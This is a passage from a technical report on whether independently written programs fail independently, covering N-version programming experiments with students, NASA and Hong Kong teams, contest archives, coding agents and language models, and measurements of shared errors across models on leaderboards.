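The following calculation is original to this report and uses invented figures. A fleet has 1,000 agents. Each week, a given store has a 2 percent chance of receiving a harmful lesson, which misleads every agent that reads from that store.

With one store, a harmful lesson misleads all 1,000 agents about once a year, which averages out to 20 agents a week. Now the operator divides the fleet among ten stores of 100 agents each. The effect depends on where harmful lessons come from:

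| Arrangement | Weekly chance of any incident | Agents misled in a typical incident | Average misled per week | Weekly chance that all 1,000 are misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One store, 2% risk | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Ten stores, each with an independent 2% risk | 18% | 100 | 20 | Negligible |
| Ten stores, each with an independent 0.2% risk | 2% | 100 | 2 | Negligible |
| Ten stores, all copying from one upstream source with a 2% risk | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

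The second row applies if a store's risk does not depend on its size. Partitioning then leaves the average number of misled agents unchanged. Weeks with an incident become about nine times as frequent, but each incident usually misleads a tenth as many agents. That helps if staff can clean up after 200 misled agents in a week. Incidents then overwhelm them in 2 percent of weeks with one store but only about 0.09 percent with ten, since that would take three incidents in the same week. If staff can handle only 50, an incident in any one of the ten stores overwhelms them, and partitioning raises the share of such weeks from 2 to 18 percent.

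The third row assumes that risk is proportional to the number of agents writing to a store. This is reasonable if harmful lessons come from isolated slips, because a tenth as many writers make about a tenth as many slips. Incidents are then no more frequent overall, and each misleads a tenth as many agents.

Partitioning has no benefit in the last row. The upstream source might be a vendor's document, a faulty tool or a central process that distributes lessons to every store. A shared model can have a similar effect by causing agents with separate stores to draw the same wrong lesson.

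Real fleets probably face both shared and independent errors. If an upstream error has a 1 percent chance of occurring each week and each store has a separate 1 percent risk of its own, using ten stores instead of one reduces the chance of a fleet-wide incident from about 2 percent to 1 percent. A hundred stores would do no better, because the upstream error would still reach all of them. Safety engineers divide failures similarly in the beta-factor method, which attributes a fixed share of a component's failures to common causes.

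The table also leaves out how long agents stay misled. A smaller store receives less evidence against a false lesson, so it may take longer to correct one. If a thousand agents produce enough contrary cases to remove a bad lesson in one day, a hundred agents might need ten days. In either case, an incident leaves agents misled for a total of 1,000 agent-days. Partitioning would then no longer reduce the average harm under the third row's assumptions, and would increase it tenfold under the second row's. Smaller stores also hold fewer useful lessons, and only experiments can measure the resulting loss.

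On the other hand, separate stores let the operator compare groups of agents. If one of ten groups of service agents begins issuing five times as many refunds as the others, the difference shows up in ordinary business records.

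## Experiments with programs written by people

Eckhardt and Lee had to invent their example of a difficulty function because they had no data on how often separately written programs fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test whether such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program separately, ran every version on a million inputs and counted the coincident failures. Researchers repeated the experiment with coding agents in 2026.

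### The missile-launch programs

The program had to decide whether radar echoes came from a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. It read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and combined the answers. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results. An earlier project had exposed ambiguities in its specification, and Knight and Leveson rewrote it before their students saw it, so the specification is an unlikely source of shared faults.

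Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the programs in Pascal and were told not to discuss the work. Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The cases were different for each program, because a single set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

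Knight and Leveson checked each program's results in the million test runs against those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted any discrepancy as a failure. They estimated that if something unusual appeared on the radar every ten minutes, a million such inputs would correspond to about twenty years of service.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on 9,656 inputs (just under 1 percent), and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

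To find out how many coincident failures independence predicts, one takes each program's measured failure rate and calculates P, the chance that at least two of the 27 fail on a random input. The measured rates give about 127 in a million, so there were roughly ten times as many coincident failures as independence predicts. The test statistic is

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where n is the number of inputs and K the number of coincident failures. It expresses the excess in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level, and the experiment gave 100.51. Larger coincidences were even further out of line: independence predicts less than one input on which three or more programs fail, and there were 704.

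Programmers working far apart still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

### Shared mistakes and unrelated ones

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults. Some were individual slips, such as the wrong index in an array, which made one program fail 1,297 times. Others were mistakes that several programmers made. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision they give different answers in borderline cases. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle at the middle point can be 180 degrees as well as zero.

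Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs, because the surrounding code determined which inputs triggered the fault. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but those programs failed together on only eight inputs. Of two programs with the straight-line fault, one failed 231 times and the other 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail.

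Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found apparently different logical errors that caused correlated failures. They concluded that some inputs are special cases that create difficulty in several parts of the solution. One programmer may make an error at one step and another at a later step, and the same input makes both programs fail. This is close to what the difficulty function describes, and it means that correcting a common misconception removes only some of the coincident failures. They judged that minor changes in how the teams worked would not have helped much.

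The launch problem may exaggerate the excess of joint failures. Bishop points out that its specification has many steps that combine many conditions into one, so error masking is unusually strong. By his analysis, masking in this program could multiply joint failures by ten or a hundred. The tenfold excess is therefore a poor guide to the excess in a program that mostly does arithmetic.

### The dispute over the experiment

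The result drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped propose N-version programming, and from three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after their first paper.

The critics called the programming casual because students had done it as coursework with no prescribed method. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments had also used students, although paid ones, and that the launch programs failed less often than any UCLA programs with published failure rates. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience and one Virginia student had none. Their programs still had correlated failures, though one such case proves little. The objection is still a reason not to apply the experiment's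 numbers to professional teams, but it gives no reason to expect that professionals' programs would fail independently.

Critics also complained that 200 acceptance cases were too few and that proper testing would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had also tested their own programs, and that no data showed that testing of any kind reduced shared faults. They noted that in UCLA's own flight-control experiment, one pair of identical faults was among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, and another pair was among only five found by later testing. These counts are too small to show a trend, and the NASA experiment described below suggests that the critics were partly right about testing.

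Avizienis went further and denied that the experiment had examined N-version programming. By then he used the term to mean a rigorous process with rules for isolating the teams and communicating with them. This objection is weak, because Knight and Leveson had followed his earlier published definition, kept the students apart and sent corrections to everyone. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and theirs was six, but much of the extra length prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the UCLA programmers less room to write different programs.

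The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted any input on which a majority of versions failed, whether or not the wrong answers matched. One critic argued that a voter goes wrong only if the wrong answers agree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no answer has also failed. Which view is right depends on the application. Swedish railways used a pair of programs that, whenever they disagreed, safely turned the signals red. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it still needs an answer when its programs disagree.

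Finally, the critics claimed that UCLA had obtained different results. But the UCLA flight-control study reported how many faults were identical and did not report a test of whether failures were independent. The cosine fault shows that a count of identical faults reveals little about independence. None of the objections overturns the narrow finding that the programs did not fail independently. The remaining limits, which Knight and Leveson stated in their original paper, are that they tested a single application and that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

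### Twenty programs for NASA

A larger experiment, sponsored by NASA, soon tested the result on a different kind of program. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues published its main analysis in 1991. Of the sixty programmers, who came from four universities, forty wrote the programs in teams of two and the other twenty later debugged them. Each program had to work out which of eight sensors, mounted on four faces of an instrument, had failed, and then calculate an aircraft's acceleration from the rest.

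*Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) reports that the programs went through 75 acceptance tests, about 1,200 certification tests and then more than 900,000 simulated flight inputs. After the first stage, one fault, caused partly by unclear wording in the specification, affected 15 of the 20 programs. After the second, no known fault affected more than five. Thorough testing had removed much of the overlap in the programs' faults, but by no means all of it.

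The remaining faults made as many as eight programs fail on the same input. Bishop reports that an average trio with majority voting still failed a quarter as often as a single program. Results varied widely between trios, however. Depending on the operating mode, between 60 and 80 percent masked every failure, while about 10 percent cut failures by a fifth or less.

Five teams at three universities made the same understandable mistake. The programs compared the instrument's four faces in pairs, making six comparisons, and a single bad face upsets the three that involve it. The five teams' programs mishandled inputs on which four comparisons failed, generally because the teams had assumed that this would never happen.

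Walker and Caglayan sorted the correlated pairs of programs by cause in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (1991). They attributed 14 pairs to the same or similar misconceptions and listed another 17 whose errors were conceptually unrelated, which agrees with what Brilliant and colleagues had found in the launch programs. They also concluded that using separate universities did not significantly reduce related errors. The different locations had given the project nominal diversity (a difference in labels that need not change which inputs cause failure).

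### The Hong Kong project

The most favourable results for N-version programming come from a later project with the same sensor problem. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) describes 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who wrote their programs in C over twelve weeks in 2002. The programs had to pass about 1,200 acceptance tests and then ran on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty never failed, and the other four failed between 2 and 2,760 times. There were only 57 coincident failures, none involving more than two programs. That is about 0.06 percent of inputs, compared with about 2 percent in the NASA experiment.

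All 57 joint failures involved one poor program, whose programmers had hard-coded the expected answers to particular test cases. It failed together with a second program 25 times and with a third 32 times.

Multiplying the programs' failure rates, which assumes independence, predicts about 63 coincident failures in total, so the overall number is no higher than chance. Individual pairs departed from independence in opposite directions. The pair with 25 joint failures was expected to have about 8. Another pair was expected to have about 17 but had none, because the two programs failed mostly in different operating conditions. With so few faulty programs, a single pair can change the total considerably.

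Cai and colleagues calculated that a majority vote among three versions would be about 15,000 times as reliable as one version. They divided the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible trios, which overstates the gain because each failing pair belongs to 32 trios and the vote fails in all of them. The corrected improvement is about 460-fold, still far better than the fourfold gain in the NASA data.

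Their comparison with NASA also probably overstates the difference in reliability. The Hong Kong programs were probably about four times as reliable as the NASA ones, not fifty times. They give average failure rates of 6.9 percent for the NASA programs and 0.14 percent for the Hong Kong programs. But they also report that the 20 NASA programs produced almost 100,000 failures in 920,746 tests, an average of about 0.5 percent per program. Knight and Leveson's reply gives a similar figure, 0.6 percent.

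It is hard to say why the coincidences fell. Cai and colleagues credit a mature specification, better teaching and a cleaner procedure, but the programming language and team size had also changed, and the experiment can't separate these influences. Despite the improvement, programmers still made some of the same mistakes. Five kinds of related fault appeared in both projects, which were 17 years apart. For example, the specification required programmers to keep only 12 bits of each sensor reading, and 11 NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams failed to do so properly.

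### Programming contests as a natural experiment

Twenty or thirty programs are too few to estimate how difficult each input is, but programming contests supply far more. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Van der Meulen, 2008) used an online contest archive with more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems. People around the world submit solutions, and the site automatically marks each one, usually as correct or as a wrong answer.

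In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) analysed the faults in 36,123 programs written for a single specification, using the Eckhardt-Lee and Littlewood-Miller models. This collection was close to the population of programs that those models treat as hypothetical. But the programs were contest entries, which are usually small, and their writers had no reason to follow the procedures that a safety-critical project would require. The archive is therefore good for studying how mistakes cluster, but it can't be used to estimate the failure rate of carefully tested control software.

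### Several correlated programs or one good one

Correlated failures removed most of the theoretical benefit of voting among the launch programs, but the remaining benefit was still useful. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, a single launch program failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, and an average trio with majority voting failed on about 0.004 percent. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of between 15 and 20. If the programs had failed independently, the factor should have been about 640. Knight and Leveson wrote in 1986 that their result did not mean N-version programming should never be used. They warned against relying on calculations that assume independence.

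In 1997, the software engineer Les Hatton used this to argue for diversity. He contended that a buyer needs to know whether several ordinary versions are more reliable together than the one excellent version that the same effort could produce, not whether the versions fail independently. He thought that they were, since voting improved reliability more than the known ways of improving a single program did, even with correlated failures. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005) likewise wrote that the possible gain from diversity appeared larger than the gain from trying to write one highly reliable program.

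Whether that holds depends on how good the programs already are, as a simple calculation by Bishop shows. Suppose each version has some chance of containing no faults, and suppose, pessimistically, that all faulty versions share the same fault. A vote among three is then safe only if at least two versions are faultless:

| Chance that one version is faultless | Risk with one version | Risk with a vote of three |
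|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.03% |

Below 50 percent, three versions are worse than one. Real faults often differ from version to version, so a vote usually does better than this. But the table compares three versions with a single version of the same quality. A team that writes only one version can spend the money it saves on testing and analysis.

Vouk and McAllister modelled the cost directly, assuming that each component's cost rises steeply with its required reliability. In one case, with a target reliability of 99.999 percent, a single program cost 316 units. Three versions with a voter cost 128 units if reliability was ten times cheaper to achieve in the voter than in a program, and 455 if it was equally expensive. The model assumes independent failures, so N-version programming would be less attractive than these figures suggest if the versions'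 failures were correlated. On the other hand, a voter that only compares outputs is often much simpler than the programs it checks.

Other forms of redundancy take less work. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes Knight's work with Paul Ammann on rerunning a program with slightly altered data when a check rejects its first answer. They tried this on faults from the launch programs, moving each radar point by between 0.001 and 0.1 units on a scale from −40 to 40. Larger moves were more likely to take the input out of the region where the program failed. The method avoided some faults more easily than others, and it needs a check that can recognise a wrong answer.

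The university experiments did little to show which of these options gives the most safety for the money. When Knight and Leveson wrote their reply, they knew of only one experiment that had compared N-version programming with an alternative, a study by Shimeall and Leveson with eight versions.

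## Experiments with programs written by language models

Language models have removed the main practical obstacle to N-version programming, which was the cost of having several teams write the same program. In 2026 researchers used coding agents to repeat the launch-interceptor experiment, and two other studies compared programs that many models wrote for contest problems.

### The launch programs, rewritten by agents

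In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the 1986 specification word for word, along with 15 worked examples. They used 23 pairings of a model with one of five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). They asked each pairing for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 failed to deliver the required program, five produced programs that crashed immediately and four produced programs that gave wrong answers. The 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs.

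Most of the programs were very good, and 27 never failed. But at least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The excess is 29 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares the experiment with the original, gives slightly different counts for each language but reaches the same conclusion.

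The excess of 3.7 times is smaller than the tenfold excess among the students' programs, but a single bad program lowers it considerably. That program failed on 10,469 inputs, so it will share some failures with other programs by chance. Without it, independence would predict only about 31 coincident failures, and the observed number would still be 429, or about 14 times as many.

Nearly all the coincident failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 launch conditions test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many agents computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same if no angle of the triangle exceeds 90 degrees. If one does, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is bigger. For example,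 the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but their circumcircle has a radius of 1.25. If the permitted radius is 1.1, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems unlikely for the circle fault, since "fits inside a circle" has only one meaning. It seems more likely that the step is hard and that many programmers, human or machine, would use a familiar formula there. Their explanation better fits a smaller fault. The specification leaves unclear which of two angles to compare with a threshold, and with limited precision the choice changes some borderline answers, much as the cosine fault did in 1986.

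Varying the language or the agent did little to make programs fail on different inputs. Among pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of 158 pairs from different agents, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent. The experiment has only one program from each combination of language and agent, so it doesn't measure how much two attempts by the same agent in the same language would differ.

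### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 trios of the 48 programs with majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. They conclude that N-version programming with agents is a useful engineering strategy.

The following calculation is original to this report and suggests that most of the gain came from outvoting one bad version. The published correlations imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Sixteen of them failed nowhere else, one had about 970 failures in all, and one was the program with 10,469. This reconstruction reproduces both the paper's average for trios and its count of 11,844 trios with no failures. The averages then break down as follows:

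| Source of failures | Average for one version | Average for a trio |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 inputs on which 18 versions fail | 157 | 131 |
| Other failures of the worst version | 209 | 0 |
| All remaining failures | 21 | Less than 0.1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

The worst version alone adds 218 to the single-version average, and all but 9 of that comes from inputs that every other version got right. Any two other versions outvote it on those inputs, which accounts for about four-fifths of the gain.

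Voting helped much less against the shared fault. The fault is in 37.5 percent of the versions, and 31 percent of trios contain at least two versions with it. The inputs that trigger it have a difficulty of 0.375 in the Eckhardt-Lee model. Because this is below one half, adding voters helps, but slowly. A vote of five would still fail on these inputs 27 percent of the time. A vote of all 48 would get them right.

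A longer acceptance test might have achieved as much as the vote. The worst version failed on about 1 input in 96, so it had a 12 percent chance of passing 200 tests and almost no chance of passing 1,000. A common set of 10,000 random tests would have had a 98 percent chance of exposing the shared fault in all 18 versions.

Most projects lack the trusted reference program that such a test needs, but they can partly replace it by comparing the versions with one another before release. When 18 programs disagree with 30, a person can look at the input and work out which output is correct. *Jas* (2026) describes this use of redundancy for an interactive application with five versions built from one shared specification. If two versions visibly differ, either one of them has a bug or the specification allows more than one reading. Much of the comparison was manual. The paper acknowledges that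 the versions are not independent, and it uses them to find errors during development. It does not claim that they would outvote errors in service. Thomas (2026) commented on the paper in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, on a system-safety mailing list, and warned that multiple language models may share weaknesses just as similarly taught people do. He hoped for further research before anyone called the technique adequate for safety applications.

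### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single specification with one dominant fault is a narrow basis for general conclusions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 contest-style problems, excluding those that nearly every model solved or failed. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages under three kinds of prompt: a plain request, one asking for step-by-step reasoning, and one asking for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five solutions for every combination. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41 percent of solutions that failed any of three basic tests, much as a real project would.

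They summarise the benefit of voting as redundancy effectiveness, the fraction of the gain expected from independent failures that voting actually delivers:

redundancy effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single).

Here R_single is the average reliability of the individual versions, R_vote is the reliability of their majority vote, and R_independent is the reliability the vote would have if the versions failed independently. Reliability is the proportion of cases in which a program or a vote passes every test for a problem. A value of 1 means that voting improved reliability as much as it would have with independent failures, 0 means that it didn't improve reliability, and a negative value means that it reduced reliability.

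Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Redundancy effectiveness was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five, so voting never delivered even half of the available gain. These rounded figures imply that independent versions would have reached roughly 0.93 and 0.95. What mattered most was whether the versions came from different models:

| Versions in the vote | Three versions | Five versions |
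|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from the same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Comparisons between rows of the table are more trustworthy than the absolute values, because the calculation for independent failures treats every test of a problem as equally hard. Programs that failed independently on each input, as in the Eckhardt-Lee model, would therefore still score below 1. Nogueira and colleagues reduce this distortion in their overlap measurements by separating ordinary tests from edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. On average, about 66 percent of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance on ordinary tests, and about 72 percent on edge cases.

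A good model alone could still be more reliable than a mixture. The most reliable combination of two models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. The combination whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, had a much higher redundancy effectiveness, 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five. For one pair of weak models, a vote of five versions was less reliable than the average single version. Among the launch programs, all 11 admitted from Codex were free of failures, so no mixture could have improved on them. An operator doesn't know in advance whether one model is this reliable, but can often find out by testing models separately before paying for a panel.

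Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs from 15 problems and found that different failures often had the same cause. On one problem, which asked whether values in a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these programs looked only at overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored where the values lay. A vote can benefit when programs fail on different tests, but these programs might still fail together on other inputs. Because most of them shared the same flaw, the number of failure patterns also exaggerates how differently the models approached the problem.

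### Pairs in which one correct program is enough

Almeida and colleagues studied a more fault-tolerant arrangement, the one-out-of-two system, which fails only if both of its programs fail on the same input. They used 19,070 programs that people had submitted to the contest archive before language models were in common use, and about 40,500 programs written by 14 models. Each program was an attempt at one of three short mathematical problems.

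Their measure is the improvement ratio, the average failure probability of one program divided by that of a pair. If failures were independent, the ratio would be 1/p, where p is the failure probability of one program. To see what happens with better programs, Almeida and colleagues removed the least reliable ones step by step and recalculated the ratio. Two of their comparisons show how much the answer depends on the problem:

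| Problem, and average failure probability of one program | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairs of one human-written and one machine-written program did best on both problems. On the 3n+1 problem, some of these mixed pairs did better than they would have if their two programs had failed independently. On Factovisors, where the task is to decide whether one number divides the factorial of another, the mixed pair was nearly twice as good as two human programs but still far worse than it would have been with independent failures.

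The models' success on 3n+1 may come from avoiding one well-known trap. A program for this problem takes two numbers, applies a simple rule repeatedly to every whole number between them, and finds the longest sequence that results. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, human programs failed about 43 percent of the time and programs from commercial models about 2.5 percent. Exactly 3,725 tests have a first number larger than the second, so many people probably assumed the smaller number would come first. The models may have avoided this mistake because the problem and discussions of it have been online for years, a possibility that Almeida and colleagues acknowledge. The models would not have that advantage on a new specification.

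Human programs sometimes did better than the models' programs. On Factovisors, in addition to the result in the table, two human programs, one in C++ and one in Java, had an improvement ratio of 817 at a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, compared with 349 for two model programs. On the third problem, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial, two human programs had a ratio of 2,093 at a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1,206 for two model programs.

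This last comparison provides almost no information about shared failures. The problem has only 99 tests, so any faulty program fails at least 1 percent of them. An average failure probability of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires nearly every program in the pool to be faultless. The human pool had 2,091 faultless programs. Adding two programs that each fail a different test gives a pool of 2,093 with the right average. A random pair then fails only if the same faulty program is drawn twice, and the improvement ratio is exactly 2,093. The models had 1,205 faultless programs, and adding one faulty program gives a ratio of 1,206. The published ratios therefore appear to reflect the number of faultless programs in each pool and to depend on only one or two faulty ones.

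Almeida and colleagues warn about such extreme values. Their most striking result is a 2.9-million-fold improvement from pairing human programs for 3n+1 with programs from open-weight models, at an average failure probability of 1 in 100,000. They call it deceptive because the system's reliability came almost entirely from the human program, and the open-weight programs merely happened to fail on different inputs. Since the improvement ratio can be large even when one of the programs is poor, an operator should also check how often the pair fails.

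### Which kinds of variation helped

Using different models clearly helped in the study of 224 problems, whereas using different agents did little to stop the launch programs from failing together. These results are compatible because the launch experiment depends almost entirely on whether an agent wrongly takes one geometric shortcut, and agents from several companies did. Models differ more when averaged over hundreds of problems, but even then, using different models gave less than half of the gain that independent failures would have brought.

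The evidence on programming languages is less consistent. Changing the language made no visible difference to the shared launch fault and a small difference across the 224 problems. Almeida and colleagues report much larger effects in some cases. On 3n+1, at a failure probability of 1 in 20,000, pairing C++ and Java programs from models improved reliability about 44,000-fold, compared with about 4,800-fold for pairs drawn from all the model programs. That result comes from the same sparsely populated region as the other extreme ratios. Because a wrong formula is wrong in any language, the choice of language may matter mainly for faults that depend on how a language handles memory, speed or large numbers.

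Easier ways of varying the programs had less effect. Rewording the prompt hardly changed which tests programs failed, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, made model-written programs fail on more varied inputs in two of Almeida's three problems. It also produced more unusable programs. On the Factovisors problem, the number of valid programs fell from 3,723 to 1,964. Raising the temperature gave no further benefit to pairs that already contained a human-written program.

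The gain also depends on how a system combines its versions. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, pooled the output of ten fairly small models. On one benchmark, the models together solved 83 percent more problems than the best single model, counting a problem as solved if any model solved it. Choosing the programs that most resembled the others missed much of this potential gain, because models often converged on the same wrong answer, an effect they call the popularity trap. Shortlisting programs that differed from one another captured up to 95 percent of the potential gain. A shortlist is useful only if someone can test which program is right, and with a good enough test a team needs only one correct version instead of a majority.

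### From small programs to open-ended work

All three studies used small programs with exact specifications and one correct answer for every input. Nogueira and colleagues call this a best case for failure independence, because real projects add ambiguity, tangled dependencies and changing requirements. They argue that if failures overlap even here, independence is unlikely in harder settings. The argument is reasonable for mistakes that come from a vague instruction, which every agent may misread in the same way. It is weaker for large tasks that agents can complete in quite different ways. Voting is also harder on those tasks, because two acceptable solutions may look nothing alike and a voter can't simply compare them. Campos (2026), a co-author of both contest-problem studies, lists realistic problems as a future direction in the talk *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs*.

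Some evidence comes from real software, though not from voting experiments. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 212 past tasks from open-source projects. In each task, the original developers had introduced a defect that someone later fixed. On average, the models completed 61 percent of the tasks, but did so without the defect in only 15 percent. When five of the models were told about the defect, they fixed it 91 percent of the time. The models could mostly write the fix but did not notice that they needed one.

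In one of these tasks, all eleven models missed a defect that changing a single line would have prevented. A library had to perform two steps in a different order, which made it read a stream of values twice when the stream could be read only once. This is weak evidence of a shared blind spot because, with success rates this low, eleven models that failed independently would all fail on about one task in six.

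Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, provide better evidence of overlap. They asked agents running ten models to search 20 code repositories for bugs and compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. No agent found more than 21 percent of those bugs. They ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, nine times. The other models' success rate was 87 percent for bugs that Luna found every time and 5 percent for bugs that it never found. If the other models had found bugs at random within each type, both rates would have been between 12 and 17 percent.

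Most of the agents' other findings were also real bugs, but of a different kind from those the maintainers fixed. The agents more often reported wrong arithmetic or comparisons, while the maintainers more often fixed missing cases for supported kinds of input. The bugs the maintainers fixed were also more likely to show up only in a particular environment or in the program's visible output. Some of this difference may come from the method, since the agents mainly read code while maintainers also hear from users. Replacing one model with another does not add reports from users. An operator who wants a second check that fails differently may gain more from running the software as its users would than from asking another model to read the same code.

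## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistakes

The programming experiments cover a few hundred tasks at most, but public leaderboards contain hundreds of models' answers to thousands of exam questions. Researchers have used these answers to measure how often models from different developers share mistakes. The results are hard to compare, partly because the studies define a shared mistake differently.

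### Ways to measure shared error

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, each with four options. Each model gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 10 questions, and on 6 of those they choose the same wrong option. Several common measures describe this pair:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error rate | 10 of 100 questions | 10% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 6 of 10 questions | 60% |
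| Error correlation | (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Agreement adjusted for accuracy and chance | (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) | 0.31 |

The joint error rate matters most when one correct model is enough to prevent harm. In a vote, agreement on the same wrong answer matters more, because models that give different wrong answers split their votes.

The error correlation compares the joint error rate with the 4 percent that independent failures would give. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the relationship as

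P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation. Two inaccurate models can therefore fail together often even if the correlation is low.

The last row of the table follows a measure from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). Raw agreement rises with accuracy, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two independent models with 90 percent accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions, compared with 50 percent for two models with 50 percent accuracy. The measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent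 ones.

For larger groups, the simplest measure is the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong.

### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons. It covers the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picking.

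Two Llama models from Meta had an obvious reason to agree, since one was built on the other, and they gave the same answer on 97 percent of the questions both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9 percent, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Buying both of these models would have given an operator almost no diversity.

Shared origin and accuracy both predicted agreement, but by amounts that differed between the two datasets. On HELM, pairs from the same developer agreed about 2 percentage points more often, and pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the increase was about 7 points for a shared developer, about 8 for a shared base architecture, and about 5 for the same difference in accuracy.

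In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each of 20 firms rank applicants with a randomly chosen model and interview the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the roughly 0.3 percent expected if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is due to error.

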